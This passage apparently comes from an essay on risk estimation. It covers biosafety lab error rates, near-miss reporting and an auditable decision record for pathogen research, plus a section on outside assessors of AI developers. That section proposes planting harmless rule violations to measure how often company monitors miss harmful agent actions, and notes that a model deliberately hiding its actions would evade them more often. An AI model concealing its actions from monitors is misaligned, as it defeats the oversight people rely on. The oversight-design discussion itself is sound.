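Setting a fair charge requires an absolute estimate of risk, which Gryphon's team said it could not provide. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) attributes this to a lack of data that researchers could collect fairly cheaply. The United States had neither a complete count of laboratory incidents nor a reliable count of high-containment laboratories, so nobody could calculate a base rate.

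Data on human error were just as scarce, even though Gryphon found that error was the main source of risk. In its model, staff were about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Gryphon found only one set of error measurements from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota, so it took most of its error rates from other industries, mainly aerospace and nuclear power.

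Later experiments have begun to replace the borrowed numbers. For *Rate of Errors During Routine Biological Manipulations*, Kim, Wyneken and colleagues (2024) added dummy samples containing a fluorescent tracer to the routine work of clinical laboratories in Brazil, Jordan and Tunisia, and looked for spills at the end of the shift. They also asked volunteers at two American universities to pipette the tracer repeatedly into plates with 96 small wells. The median error rate was about 4 per 1,000 manipulations for volunteers with significant laboratory experience and about 8 for those with little. If each well counts as one manipulation, an experienced person has about a one in three chance of a spill on each plate.

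The two settings gave similar rates, so volunteers who know the liquid is harmless seem to be a reasonable guide to real work. The volunteers also reported their own mistakes, but noticed at most 52% of them. In the earlier recalculation of Fouchier's chain, the pandemic risk was ten times higher if half of exposures go unnoticed than if 5% do. The new result supports the higher figure but doesn't settle the question, because most spills infect nobody and Fouchier's staff handle the virus inside sealed boxes. Repeating the experiment in those boxes would be cheap and measure something much closer to the disputed number.

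Casagrande lists other questions that experiments could answer, such as how often workers contaminate their hands when removing gloves, and whether the more elaborate equipment in European laboratories makes them safer. He also suspects that 20% of workers cause 80% of the harm from accidents. If so, retraining or removing those workers would cut the risk by 80%, or by 75% if their colleagues took over their work. Either reduction is larger than the one from testing everyone five times a week. In 2019 he estimated that a good research programme would cost $10 million a year, which was 0.2% of the budget of the NIH's infectious disease institute.

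Experiments cannot measure how often accidents happen in practice, so regulators also need reports. Aviation regulators learned this in 1974, when TWA flight 514 crashed near Washington's Dulles airport and killed 92 people. A United Airlines flight had narrowly avoided a crash from the same cause weeks earlier. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system that let people report even minor mistakes without being blamed. Accident rates have since fallen to about a third of their level in the early 1970s, though better aircraft and training probably explain part of the improvement.

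Ritterson and Casagrande want laboratories to report near misses in a standard way. A near miss is an event that required a response but harmed nobody. Institutions have been reluctant to share these reports because they fear bad publicity, and because without a standard definition, laboratories that report more honestly look less safe. Canada shows that a national system is possible. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* reports 3.7 exposure incidents per 100 active licences in 2022, the lowest rate since 2016. The fall could mean that laboratories became safer or that they reported less. Tracer experiments or anonymous blood tests for past infections could help show which.

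### Incident reports and outside assessors for AI

AI developers have near misses too, such as an agent that breaks into a website without causing lasting damage. State laws require developers to report only serious incidents. Anthropic found some of its own incidents only after events at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. In July 2026, METR outlined which questions an outside investigation of such events should answer and what access investigators would need.

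Anthropic has since given outsiders more access. In September, it announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that assessors would work inside the company, where they could observe models during training, follow decisions and talk to employees. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

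The following month Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This arrangement is an improvement on METR's review of the misalignment argument, which Anthropic could have blocked.

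OpenAI kept more control over an outside evaluation in June. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model under a nondisclosure agreement, and the company's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

With access like METR's at Anthropic, an assessor could measure the share of harmful actions that a company's monitoring misses, a figure AI risk estimates now lack. The assessor could plant 60 harmless rule violations in the work of AI agents. If the monitors caught all 60, the rule of three would put the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence. The rate could be higher for a model that deliberately hid its actions, since it would be harder to catch. Assessors should also state whether any redacted passage affected their conclusion, because otherwise readers can't tell how much the redaction matters.

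### A decision record that another person can audit

When officials approve research without publishing their reasons, outsiders can't check the decision. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* criticizes the US health department for approving experiments on enhanced pathogens this way. The approval became public only through reports in January 2019. A useful record can fit on one page. For the invented proposal, it might read as follows.

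| Entry | What the official writes |
|---|---|
| Event and unit | A pandemic that starts with an accidentally infected worker, per laboratory-year; theft and misuse need a separate assessment |
| Estimates | Critics: 1 in 1,000. Applicant: 3 in 100 billion |
| Factors in dispute | The share of exposures that go unnoticed; the effects of drugs and quarantine |
| Pooling rule | Arithmetic mean with a 10% weight on the critics' estimate, because the two rest on incompatible assumptions; result 1 in 10,000 |
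| Decision rule | Approve if expected lives saved exceed expected deaths; with 1,000 lives saved and 20 million at risk, the limit is 1 in 20,000 |
| Decision | No work with the virus yet; the laboratory may take the spill test once |
| Conditions if it passes | One laboratory, weekly tests of all staff, and a report of every exposure within a day |
| What would reverse the decision | A pass lowers the weight to 1.4% and permits the work; an unreported exposure, or evidence that the research would save fewer than about 270 lives a year, stops it again |

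An auditor can repeat the arithmetic and see which judgment the decision depends on. An official who gives the critics' estimate a weight of 3% instead of 10% gets a pooled risk of about 1 in 33,000 and would approve the work immediately. That official and the one who chose 10% then know that they disagree about the weight, and can ask each other for reasons. The record should also keep earlier versions, so that nobody can quietly change the pass mark after seeing a result.

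A record for an AI model needs the same entries, including a numerical range for any risk that the developer calls "low". Even a range from one in 100 to one in a million per year would be more informative than the word, and a later incident could show that the range was wrong.
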